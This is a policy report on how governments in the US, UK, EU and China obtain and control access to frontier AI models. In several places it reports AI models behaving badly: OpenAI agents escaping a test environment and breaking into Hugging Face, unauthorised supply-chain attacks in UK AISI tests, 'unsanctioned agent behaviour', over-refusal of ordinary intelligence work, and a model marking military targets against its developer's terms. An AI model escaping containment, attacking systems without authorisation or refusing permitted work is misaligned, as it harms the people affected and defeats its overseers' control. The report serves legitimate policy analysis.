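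The evidence that the NSA knew of the attack is circumstantial. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, cites a change the agency made to its list of approved algorithms in 2015. It dropped the 256-bit curve P-256 and kept the larger P-384, which has an estimated strength of 192 bits. Yet it accepted other methods, including RSA, at only 128 bits, the strength that P-256 was supposed to have. It also advised suppliers that had not yet adopted elliptic curves not to spend much on doing so. Wang suspects that the NSA had found an expensive but feasible attack on the smaller curves, and writes that Alfred Menezes, a cryptographer who has studied the 2015 change, suspects the same.

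There are more ordinary explanations. The NSA already required P-384 for top-secret information, and in 2015 it may simply have extended that requirement to everything. It said at the time that progress in quantum computing had made elliptic curves a poor long-term choice, and that it was allowing RSA because older systems would stay in use longer than planned.

Wang also asks how the NSA could be confident in December that P-384 was still safe if it had learned of the attack only a few weeks earlier. But according to VandeHei, the agency had been talking to the companies since the summer, which would have given its mathematicians months to study how the attack scales.

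A planted weakness, or backdoor, seems unlikely. The NSA did once put one in the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. It also supplied the starting values for a set of elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000, so cryptographers suspected it of tampering with those too. In *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, Cook (2026) considers the curves cleared after work that Anthropic researchers published in October. OpenAI and Anthropic also say the weaknesses they found are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed".

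The NSA's alarm does not show whether it already knew about the weakness. The discovery would have shocked the agency if it had known nothing, but also if it had kept the weakness secret for a decade and then learned that two companies could find it independently.

Even if Wang is right, the NSA would have made its discovery by 2015, years before anything like today's models existed. As with differential cryptanalysis, talented mathematicians would have kept a result to themselves, which would be almost no evidence of whether the agency has a better AI model. But if the NSA did not know, that would be strong evidence against a secret model, because general-purpose systems from two companies would have beaten the agency in the field where it has the most experience and the most reason to use its best AI. Whitehouse's statement makes it more likely than not that the NSA did not know, though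 not by a wide margin.

### Where a government may really lead

A government is much more likely to lead in narrow military systems. In 2023 the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had AI software fly a modified F-16 in mock close combat against an F-16 flown by a human. No chatbot could do that at the time, and the frontier developers were not trying to build anything that could. The software needed a tiny fraction of the computing power that goes into a frontier model.

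Sonar is another plausible case. A navy that has recorded foreign submarines for decades could train a small model to recognise each one by the sound of its propeller. A developer's model might be far better at everything else, but the developer would not have the recordings and would have little reason to collect them, since hardly anyone but navies would pay for a sonar model. The same may be true of models that identify foreign radars or interpret records of nuclear tests.

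In codebreaking, the NSA's secret files are not much of an advantage in looking for a new attack, because the main algorithms are public and anyone can study the mathematics of an elliptic curve. The files become more useful when the agency wants to exploit a weakness, because it then needs intercepted messages to decode.

Even a narrow government lead may partly belong to a company, because defence contractors build many military systems and may understand their software better than the armed forces that use it.

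### Signs that would change the answer

A general government lead would probably leave traces, although each of them could also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Why it would matter | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Very large chip deliveries to government buyers, or government orders that push companies down the queue | Training a frontier model takes a vast number of chips | Agencies may only want to run the companies' models |
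| A data centre using a gigawatt or more, with no known commercial user | Few other activities need so much power in one place | A company may be hiding its plans from competitors |
| A jump of tens of billions of dollars in the published intelligence total | Most secret intelligence programmes count towards it | New satellites or a war |
| Dozens of leading researchers leave the companies and do not say where they are going | A secret laboratory would need experienced people | A new start-up may be working quietly |
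| Agencies warn developers of flaws that the developers' best internal models missed | Discoveries would be coming from the government, the reverse of 2026 | Human experts or spies may have found the flaws |
| Agencies lose interest in new commercial models, even for their hardest work | They might have something better | A contract dispute or a security concern |

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. A similar drop in publications would be less useful now as a clue to a secret government AI programme, because AI companies already keep much of their best research to themselves.

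Several of these signs together would be much more convincing than any one alone. Computing power for government use will grow. In November 2025 Amazon said it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for US agencies, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, some of it in data centres for secret and top-secret work. If a single agency could use all of that at once, it would have a machine on the scale of the developers' largest sites in 2026. But Amazon presented the expansion partly as a way to give agencies access to commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude. It would be a better sign that an agency was training its own frontier model if one customer used a large share of that capacity for months and the agency also recruited experienced researchers.

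## Can early or exclusive access turn into a lead?

A government without a frontier model of its own can still try to get ahead by using companies' models before others do. Executive Order 14409 lets the US government have a covered model for up to 30 days before the trusted partners do. The value of that early access depends on how fast models improve and how quickly agencies can put one to use.

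### What 30 days are worth

AI models have very quickly become better at choosing experiments in AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended research tasks, in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same one every time, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, and human experts worked under the same limits. The score is the computing time the best expert needed divided by the time the model needed to reach the same result. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, so it needed less than half the expert's computing time.

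By this measure, the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the improvement is steady, efficiency rises by about 26% in 30 days (2^(30/91) ≈ 1.26). An agency with a model 30 days ahead on that trend could get the same results with about a fifth less computing time.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. The first and third rows of the table use the two ends of Jaffe and Sherburn's uncertainty range. The last row uses a different measure, the quality of the models' final results regardless of computing time, which has improved much more slowly. For comparison, the right-hand column shows the value of two months, roughly the America First Policy Institute's estimate of how far the companies' internal models were ahead of public ones in early 2026.

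| Ability doubles every | Gain over 30 days | Gain over two months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 months | 1.49 times | 2.26 times |
| 3.0 months | 1.26 times | 1.59 times |
| 5.0 months | 1.15 times | 1.32 times |
| 14.6 months | 1.05 times | 1.10 times |

These figures are only an illustration. Few agencies do AI research, and models' hacking or translation abilities may improve at a different rate. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and results that are easy to check, so their trend may overstate progress even for AI research. Models also improve in jumps, so the one an agency receives early may be much better than its predecessor or hardly better at all.

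The developer normally has the model first. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview dates the first internal use of an early version to 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April. If the review scheme had existed then and taken the full 30 days before the announcement, the government would have received the model 12 days after Anthropic's staff did.

The head starts also do not accumulate. A government that gets five models in a row 30 days early is still only 30 days ahead. But some benefits of early access could last longer. If the NSA used a model under review to find unknown flaws in foreign routers, those flaws would stay useful until someone else found or fixed them. It is unclear whether the unpublished framework allows this.

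### Do developers' staff lose access during a review?

The comparison would change if developers had to stop using their own models while the government examined them. Some reports suggest that they do, but those reports are based on one sentence from Axios. On 4 August, citing people briefed on the White House meetings, Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. It did not say whose employees, and its next sentence was about keeping the models in high-security environments and logging who used them.

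Two days later, Nolan (2026) wrote in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that this "seems to suggest" limits on the company's own staff. Blaze Media (2026) then stated as fact that AI company employees have limited use of new models for 30 days, although it cited only Axios and offered no new evidence.

The sentence could easily refer to government employees. Limited access with detailed logs would be an obvious way to meet the order's requirements on confidentiality and insider risk. It could also refer to the few company engineers who look after the copy under review. A general ban on developers' staff seems least likely, because the White House wants models that are nearly ready for release, and engineers need to keep testing and fixing them until launch.

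But officials had a reason to worry about internal use. A week before the briefing, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Nolan links an unreleased model to the attack and notes that earlier proposals for governing AI often overlooked companies' internal use. The rules may also have changed since August. People familiar with the briefing told Mitchell that some in the industry felt they had received little guidance, while others described the framework as still evolving.

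Sam Altman called OpenAI's review of Astra "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. This is weak evidence that company staff kept access to the model, since "productive" would be a surprising description of a month without it. But neither side has to publish the results of a review or even confirm that one took place, so staff access could be limited without the public knowing.

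If such a limit does exist, it could briefly put the government ahead. In the invented example of Heron and Ibis, government testers receive Heron on 10 April, a month before its release. If the developer's staff had to stop using Heron that day, they would go back to an older model, and the government would be ahead for three weeks. On 1 May the developer would finish training Ibis and retake the lead, because it had not yet submitted Ibis for review.

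The developer would also lose some research time. If Heron were 1.26 times as efficient as the older model at choosing experiments, staff using the older model during the 30-day review would do as much experimental work as they could have done in about 24 days with Heron. To keep the government ahead for longer, officials would have to restrict every strong internal model as soon as it finished training, and nobody has reported anything close to that.

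### The government's own delays

Only a few reviewers get the 30-day head start. Most officials wait for a version that their agency has approved and paid for, and the wait depends on how they get it. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) cites a company spokesperson as saying that federal customers got it one day later. Defense One had dated federal access to August, but OpenAI is in a better position to know.

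The quick start was possible because the service already had security authorisation. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API had been authorised under FedRAMP. GPT-5.6 became available through that service, apparently without a separate approval for the new models.

Agencies that rely on Amazon's government cloud waited until 24 August, 46 days after the public release, for the mid-range Terra and the cheaper Luna, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). The notice did not mention Sol, the third model in the series. Models can take even longer to reach classified networks.

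CISA, which helps protect services such as banks and power plants, waited much longer for Mythos Preview. Axios reported in April that CISA did not have the model, although the NSA was using it and CAISI was reportedly testing it. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what Mythos could do. Axios could not establish why access was delayed, but CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and its acting director had told lawmakers that its resources were "more limited than I would like".

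CISA got full access to Mythos Preview around the second week of June, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). That was about two months after Anthropic announced the model, and by then it had launched the successor, Mythos 5. At any of the doubling times in the table, a two-month delay outweighs a 30-day head start. The June order had just asked CISA and two other agencies to develop a test for models of this kind.

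Getting the model did not end the delay. A US official told Defense One that the Office of the National Cyber Director had still not set clear rules for how CISA should use it. Technology leaders at other agencies had complained privately that the office had not briefed them properly on using Mythos to look for software flaws.

The national security agencies need trained staff too. The White House memorandum NSPM-11 called for an AI training curriculum by early October 2026, along with the first steps towards a reserve of outside experts. These measures would probably help most offices more than another few weeks of early access, since an untrained analyst may get little out of even the best model.

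A shortage of computing power can also hold an agency back. In the spring, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials worried about the model's hacking abilities, but also that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve both the new customers and the government.

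Requests of this kind can put a government further ahead of the public without improving its own model, but stronger restrictions can backfire. The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 led to what *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes as a 19-day shutdown. For part of that time, the government's own order left one of its most skilled users of Mythos 5, the NSA, worse off.

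### What would give a government a real lead

A government that had exclusive use of the best model, shutting out even the developer's staff, would probably gain only a short lead. Opus 5.5 matched Mythos 5.1 on Anthropic's cyber tests three weeks after Mythos 5.1 came out. To stay ahead, the government would have to take each new model from every leading company, and the companies would soon have little reason to build models they could neither use nor sell.

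A lead gained by controlling a developer's computing power could last longer. An agency with the same model as the developer but many more chips could run far more copies and search far more code for flaws. The developer would have fewer chips for training its next model. But unless the agency had people who could train a new model, much of its lead would come from slowing the developer down.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct the supply of materials, services and facilities for national defence, and require companies to put government orders ahead of other customers'. An order under the act could plausibly put an agency first in the queue for chips or cloud computing. In 2023 the Biden administration used the act's information-gathering powers to make developers report their largest training runs.

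It is much less clear that the act could force a company to train a model it did not want to build, or to remove a model's safeguards. The company might well challenge such an order in court, and its engineers could resign. Even if the order succeeded, the government would gain a lead only if the order also stopped the company from using its own model or took so many of its resources that it could not build a better one.

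Training its own models would give a government the most durable lead. The computing plan in NSPM-11 is a possible first step. It should include high-security computing facilities and a test range where agencies can try out AI for national security work. The president's science adviser and budget director had until 3 September 2026 to draw up the plan with the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the NSA and the director of national intelligence.

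The facilities are meant for AI systems "operating at scale", which sounds more like running models than training them. The same chips can often do both, so the size of the sites matters more than the wording. Several thousand chips would let many analysts use commercial models on secret documents, while several hundred thousand, with an experienced research team, could be the start of a government frontier programme. Under the memorandum, the Energy Department must also develop national security uses of AI through the Genesis Mission, including in partnership with private companies, so the companies will probably remain central to the government's plans.

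### Should the state run the leading project?

The most ambitious proposal is for the government to lead a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is much more capable than people at every task. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year studying how this might work and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers and intelligence professionals. Their main argument is about security. They believe Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer. US agencies do not spy on American companies in the same way, so the Chinese government might learn of a company's breakthrough before the US government does.

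Harris and Harris also think competition discourages companies from improving security, because strict security slows research. A former OpenAI researcher told them the company probably expected a minor penalty at most for poor security, though he said this was a guess. A government project could build its own secure data centre, vet its staff and try to disrupt rival countries' projects.

Much of this evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and the published version is redacted in places, so outsiders cannot check the strongest claims. The milder claim that security was weak has better support. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. In 2024 no developer met the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Harris and Harris also complained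 that the government did not know what the companies were building, but this complaint is weaker now that CAISI and the NSA examine some unreleased models.

Belfield also argues from cost. He expected that by 2030 a leading training run could need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and five gigawatts of power, which almost no company could afford. That argument is somewhat weaker now, because the industry's capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

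Belfield proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies rather than a purely American government project. It would begin with a pilot and eventually absorb the other frontier projects. He thinks it could be safer and more legitimate than a project run by one country or by large technology companies, and less threatening to rivals. With no other American developer to overtake it, a single project could also stop to test a dangerous model.

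Concentrated power is the most serious objection. Harris and Harris accept that traditional checks and balances were not designed for superintelligence, and they want controls like those on nuclear weapons, so that no one person or group could use it unchecked. The Center for American Progress worries about the administration's existing influence over releases, and imagines officials secretly giving the Republican National Committee a new model before an election while keeping it from the Democrats. This kind of abuse would be easier if the government owned the model, because there would be no independent company to object.

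A state project could also lose many of the people who know how to build these models. Harris and Harris say that a large share of frontier researchers at American companies are Chinese nationals, and they treat this as a security risk. If the project excluded those researchers, some might take their skills to another country.

The project would also have trouble getting secure hardware. Data centres depend on Chinese components, Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and Harris and Harris estimate that bringing production to the United States would take years. The companies would move further ahead while the project waited for trusted parts, but if it went ahead without them, it might install equipment that a rival had already compromised.

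Seeking a lead could also speed up the AI race. Harris and Harris think the race has already begun and point to Chinese plans to spend the equivalent of about $250 billion on AI infrastructure. But an open American attempt to gain what they call a "decisive – possibly permanent" advantage would give China more reason to hurry. It might also encourage sabotage, which they already expect if an American company gets close to superintelligence. They also acknowledge that nobody may be able to control such a system, and that careful work on control would compete with the pressure to move quickly.

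Better security is the strongest reason for a state project, but the government can pursue it without taking over the research. NSPM-11 directs agencies to help willing companies vet staff, share intelligence about threats and protect data centres. The case for a state project becomes much weaker if that help keeps foreign spies out, and stronger if a rival steals a leading model anyway.

A state project looks much less promising as a way to overtake the developers. It would probably start well behind them, and building secure sites and hiring staff would take time. It could avoid that delay by absorbing the companies' researchers, chips and models, but its initial lead would then come from taking over the industry's work.

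## What access do governments outside the United States have?

Most countries have no frontier developer of their own, so their governments depend on companies that are answerable first to the US government. Britain gets models through voluntary agreements, while the European Union has legal powers to demand access. China has leading developers and regulates them closely, but little is publicly known about what its security agencies get from them.

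### What UK AISI receives

No law requires developers to give UK AISI their models. In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the British government would make the testing agreements mandatory. He was confident that Trump would not object, according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. The commitments were still voluntary in September 2026, when Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, asked whether they remained sufficient after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

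The British government does not publish a list of the models it receives. In January 2026, an MP asked whether UK AISI had the same early access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as it had to Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, now Britain's AI minister, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" because of commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In another answer in April, also on Parallel Parliament, he put the total at more than 30 models. Outsiders have to work out the rest from the test results that UK AISI and the developers publish.

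UK AISI gets models early and with fewer safeguards. It tested GPT-6 Astra before the public release and without OpenAI's standard safeguards, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, reaching a target by tampering with software the target relies on, in 29.2% of the simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

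*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports tests of both models with their cyber safeguards disabled. The target was Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. UK AISI had spent five months building it and expected it to defeat every model released in 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. UK AISI published the results in December, after OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, so they are evidence that it had access to models with reduced safeguards, but not that it had early access.

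UK AISI has also received more than one version of the same model. An early version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later one in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Anthropic gave its partners the later version, so UK AISI would have underestimated what they were getting if it had seen only the early one.

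It is harder to tell how deep the access goes. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute wrote before its 2025 change of name, lists fine-tuning among the methods the institute used to draw out a model's abilities. The paper does not name the models, and some may have been open-weight, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI lets British officials retrain its models.

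Time is another limit. The same document describes three tiers of testing:

- Light tests are automated. They take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
- Standard tests add manual work, such as devising new attacks, and take one to two weeks.
- Elevated tests bring in full teams of specialists and can take several weeks.

Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week in 2025. By UK AISI's own estimates, that was long enough to run the light tests but probably not to finish the standard ones.

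### The reported route to British intelligence

In April 2026, Axios reported that Britain's intelligence services had access to Mythos Preview through UK AISI, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*. This route is plausible because UK AISI is part of the government and, according to Parallel Parliament, Narayan had told Parliament a month earlier that it worked with the national security community.

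"Access" could mean that intelligence officers used the model for their own work, that they helped to design UK AISI's tests, or only that they read the results. GCHQ certainly reads the results in some form, since its National Cyber Security Centre commented on the Zero Energy test and warned that some British companies' networks could be vulnerable. There is no comparable evidence that GCHQ has used Mythos against foreign networks, and it would presumably need separate permission from Anthropic to do so.

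### Washington's request to go first

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to UK AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes fears in Britain that only the US government would be able to review frontier models.

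Later that month Politico reported a likely reason: the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior US official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment.

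The US official also said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", but earlier practice seemed more relaxed. eWeek points out that UK AISI had tested Mythos 5 even though Anthropic limited that model to selected American organisations. UK AISI had also tested Astra only days before Mythos 5.1 came out. The official may still have been right, because the US government reviewed Astra too, and British testers could have received it after the US government did.

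UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1 at its release, in a letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. US policy explains this better than Anthropic's own security concerns, though those may also have played a part. UK AISI had recently reported "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5 in its tests, and Anthropic had paused some outside cyber evaluations while it tightened security. But a problem with one British test would hardly have led the company to exclude every foreign organisation. Anthropic also said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones.

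The British government played the matter down in public. It said UK AISI was still working closely with the US government and both companies, and said of the risks from AI that "no country can tackle them alone".

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan had lobbied for the change, and the next day he announced that Britain would keep its early access. In November UK AISI tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before its release, which is the best evidence that the reversal took effect.

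### What the episode means for an ally

To get access to a company's models, UK AISI needs the consent of both the company and the company's government. In September, its good relations with Anthropic and OpenAI were not enough, even with an April 2024 agreement with its US counterpart that included sharing access to models.

The White House had only made a request, but the companies had good reason to take it seriously. enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, relaying Politico's account, reports that they had to choose between shutting out one of the best-resourced government testers in the world and displeasing the Trump administration. Anthropic already knew how damaging a dispute could be. The June export controls had forced it to disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide within hours because it could not check its users' nationality, according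 to the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026).

Britain has some influence because UK AISI's staff test developers' models and find jailbreaks and dangerous behaviour that the companies can then fix. A government without this expertise would have had less to offer and might have waited longer for a reversal.

But the reversal gave Britain no new right to the models. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how durable the arrangement was, he said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that he also argued Britain should develop more technology itself, which would take years. A law like the one Kyle proposed would be quicker, but it could leave a developer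 facing a British order to hand over a model and an American order not to.

### The European Union's legal powers

The EU already has such a law, the AI Act, adopted in 2024. It covers general-purpose AI models and places extra duties on developers of those with "systemic risk". A model falls into that group by default if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

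Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand documents and information from a developer. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if that information is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can request access through an API, or deeper access, including to the source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could impose these fines.

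On paper this is a much stronger right than Britain's, but it has gaps. The duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, so a developer can avoid them by keeping a model out of Europe. The Commission may learn of a model before launch through the notification rule, but unlike the US framework, the Act does not give it a fixed period to test the model before release. Evaluations are meant to check compliance and risk, so an EU country's intelligence agency could not use Article 92 to get a model for its own operations.

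The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, covers access for outside evaluators rather than EU officials. It asks signatories to give these evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, "appropriate" can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative processes", and the Code does not define these terms. They suggest that the three standards correspond to their own three access levels, which range from questioning a model to studying its internal calculations, but a developer could defend a narrower reading.

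The Code is more specific about models already on the market. It asks developers to give enough independent evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. Developers are exempt if the model is similar to or safer than one already shown to be safe. European researchers could therefore get a less restricted model than European officials have.

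The EU's powers did not guarantee it access to Mythos. In May 2026 European governments were seeking models like Mythos for their own security testing, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). They had to ask because the Commission could not yet fine anyone for refusing, and Anthropic had never put Mythos Preview on general sale. The Commission could impose fines by the time Mythos 5.1 came out in September, but Anthropic said that nobody outside the United States had the model, which rules out every EU body.

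The Commission might have been able to get around this through Fable 5.1, the public model with the same weights. If Fable 5.1 was on sale in the EU, the Commission could have opened an evaluation of it and asked for access with the classifiers off, which would have been very close to having access to Mythos. Anthropic might have objected that the Act covers only the product it sells in Europe, or that US policy forbade it to share the unrestricted version.

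### What the Chinese state is known to receive

China's rules let officials examine many models before their public release, mainly to control the models' output. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. During an inspection, a company must explain the source and size of its training data, how it labelled the data and how its algorithms work, and give officials the technical help they need.

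A technical standard that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 shows what the assessment covers. The company prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were also asking companies' models questions directly, many of them about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping.

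CAISI and UK AISI want models that refuse less so that they can measure dangerous abilities, whereas China's registration process checks whether a model refuses enough. Officials who complete that process learn a lot about how the model handles questions on Tiananmen Square, but perhaps very little about whether it can break into a power company's network.

The Interim Measures also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, so they give the regulator no routine view of internal models.

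China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 may give the government broader access, because it requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. An intelligence agency could plausibly use it to demand a helpful-only model, or the weights of a model still in training, and the company could not tell anyone. It is not publicly known whether this has happened, whether the security agencies routinely receive early copies of models, or whether any of them has fine-tuned a leading model on secret data.

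Chinese developers have published the weights of many models, including some of the strongest from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Agencies in any country can download and modify these models as freely as the NSA can, without having to demand access. The Chinese government would have an advantage over other governments with these models only if it had early access, got help from the developer's engineers, or added private data.

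The state's power over companies does not mean it has stronger models than they do. As in the United States, a developer that hands over its best model still has that model and the staff to build the next one. A secret arrangement might give the state a better model than outsiders expect, but a company would most likely still have built it.

### Four governments compared

The table covers each government's access to the developers it mainly deals with: American companies for the first three, and Chinese companies for China.

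| | Legal basis | Timing | Depth of access on the public record | Dependence on goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary agreements and a voluntary review scheme, with export controls and other powers in reserve | Before release, and up to 30 days before trusted partners under the review scheme | Models with safeguards reduced or removed; custody of one model's weights at Los Alamos | Moderate: companies can decline, but may fear the consequences |
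| Britain | Voluntary agreements | Often before release, sometimes with less than a week to test | Models with safeguards disabled, and successive early copies | High: needs the consent of the companies and, in practice, of Washington |
| European Union | Binding powers under the AI Act, plus a voluntary Code of Practice | Mainly after a model reaches the EU market | A right to request deep access, including source code | Low for models sold in the EU, high for models kept out of it |
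| China | Binding registration rules and a broad intelligence law | Before public launch for registered services; unknown for internal models | Questioning the model and inspecting information about its training data; anything deeper is unknown | Low |

Legal power is a poor guide to documented access. Britain has the weakest legal position of the four, yet far more is known about the unrestricted models it has tested than about any that EU officials have used. Developers had reasons to cooperate with UK AISI years before the EU could fine them for refusing, and the institute had time to hire people who could make good use of a model that arrived a few days before launch. The Commission would need similar staff to get much out of Article 92, because a right to inspect source code is of little use to an office that cannot run its own tests.

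## Who decides what a government may do with a less restricted model?

A developer that gives a government a less restricted model still has to agree with the government on what officials may use it for. US law barely addresses who should make the final decision, so the two sides bargain, and each can put pressure on the other. In 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from military work because the company would not drop two limits. A few months later, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from the company's two strongest models.

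### What each side can do

A developer can write limits into the contract, train the model to refuse, filter requests, monitor use, or withdraw the service. Where the model runs determines how many of these controls still work after delivery.

The best public description of who controls such a model comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the public version of Claude is limited by its training, by safeguards that can step in during a conversation, and by a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, has a monitor that scores each request for risk but cannot block any, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Once a model is on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot read the requests, alter the model or shut it down. To change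 the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before using it.

On those systems, Anthropic could limit how the model was used only through contract terms, which it could not enforce or even check, and through whatever refusals it had trained into the model.

A model's refusals do not always match its developer's terms. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that Claude refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence, which are ordinary intelligence work. A model may also do what the terms forbid. Anthropic's rules of 8 October 2026 forbid using Claude to build targeting software. But when the evaluation firm Vals AI asked Claude Fable 5.2 to mark military targets in computer-generated drone images, it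 marked at least one in 73% of its responses and no filter intervened, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. Anthropic called the findings "not acceptable" and said it was building more safeguards.

The simplest way for the government to put pressure on a developer is to buy from another company. It can also formally exclude a supplier, which is harsher because contractors then have to keep that supplier's products out of their government work. Export controls let the Commerce Department decide which foreigners may use a model. In an emergency, the president could try to use the Defense Production Act to compel a company to supply a model.

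### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Anthropic and the Pentagon had a good relationship until late 2025. The Pentagon had given the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 they signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The usage terms for Pentagon work were already looser than the public ones. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, which may explain how the NSA could consider using Mythos for offensive work when Anthropic's published exceptions seemed to forbid it. The terms had always barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human.

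In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so the demand applied to other AI companies too.

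Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged draft contract terms from December to early March. During that time, an Anthropic executive asked a military software supplier about Claude's use in a sensitive overseas operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says that press reports Anthropic gave the court identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, but officials began to doubt whether they could rely on Claude during operations.

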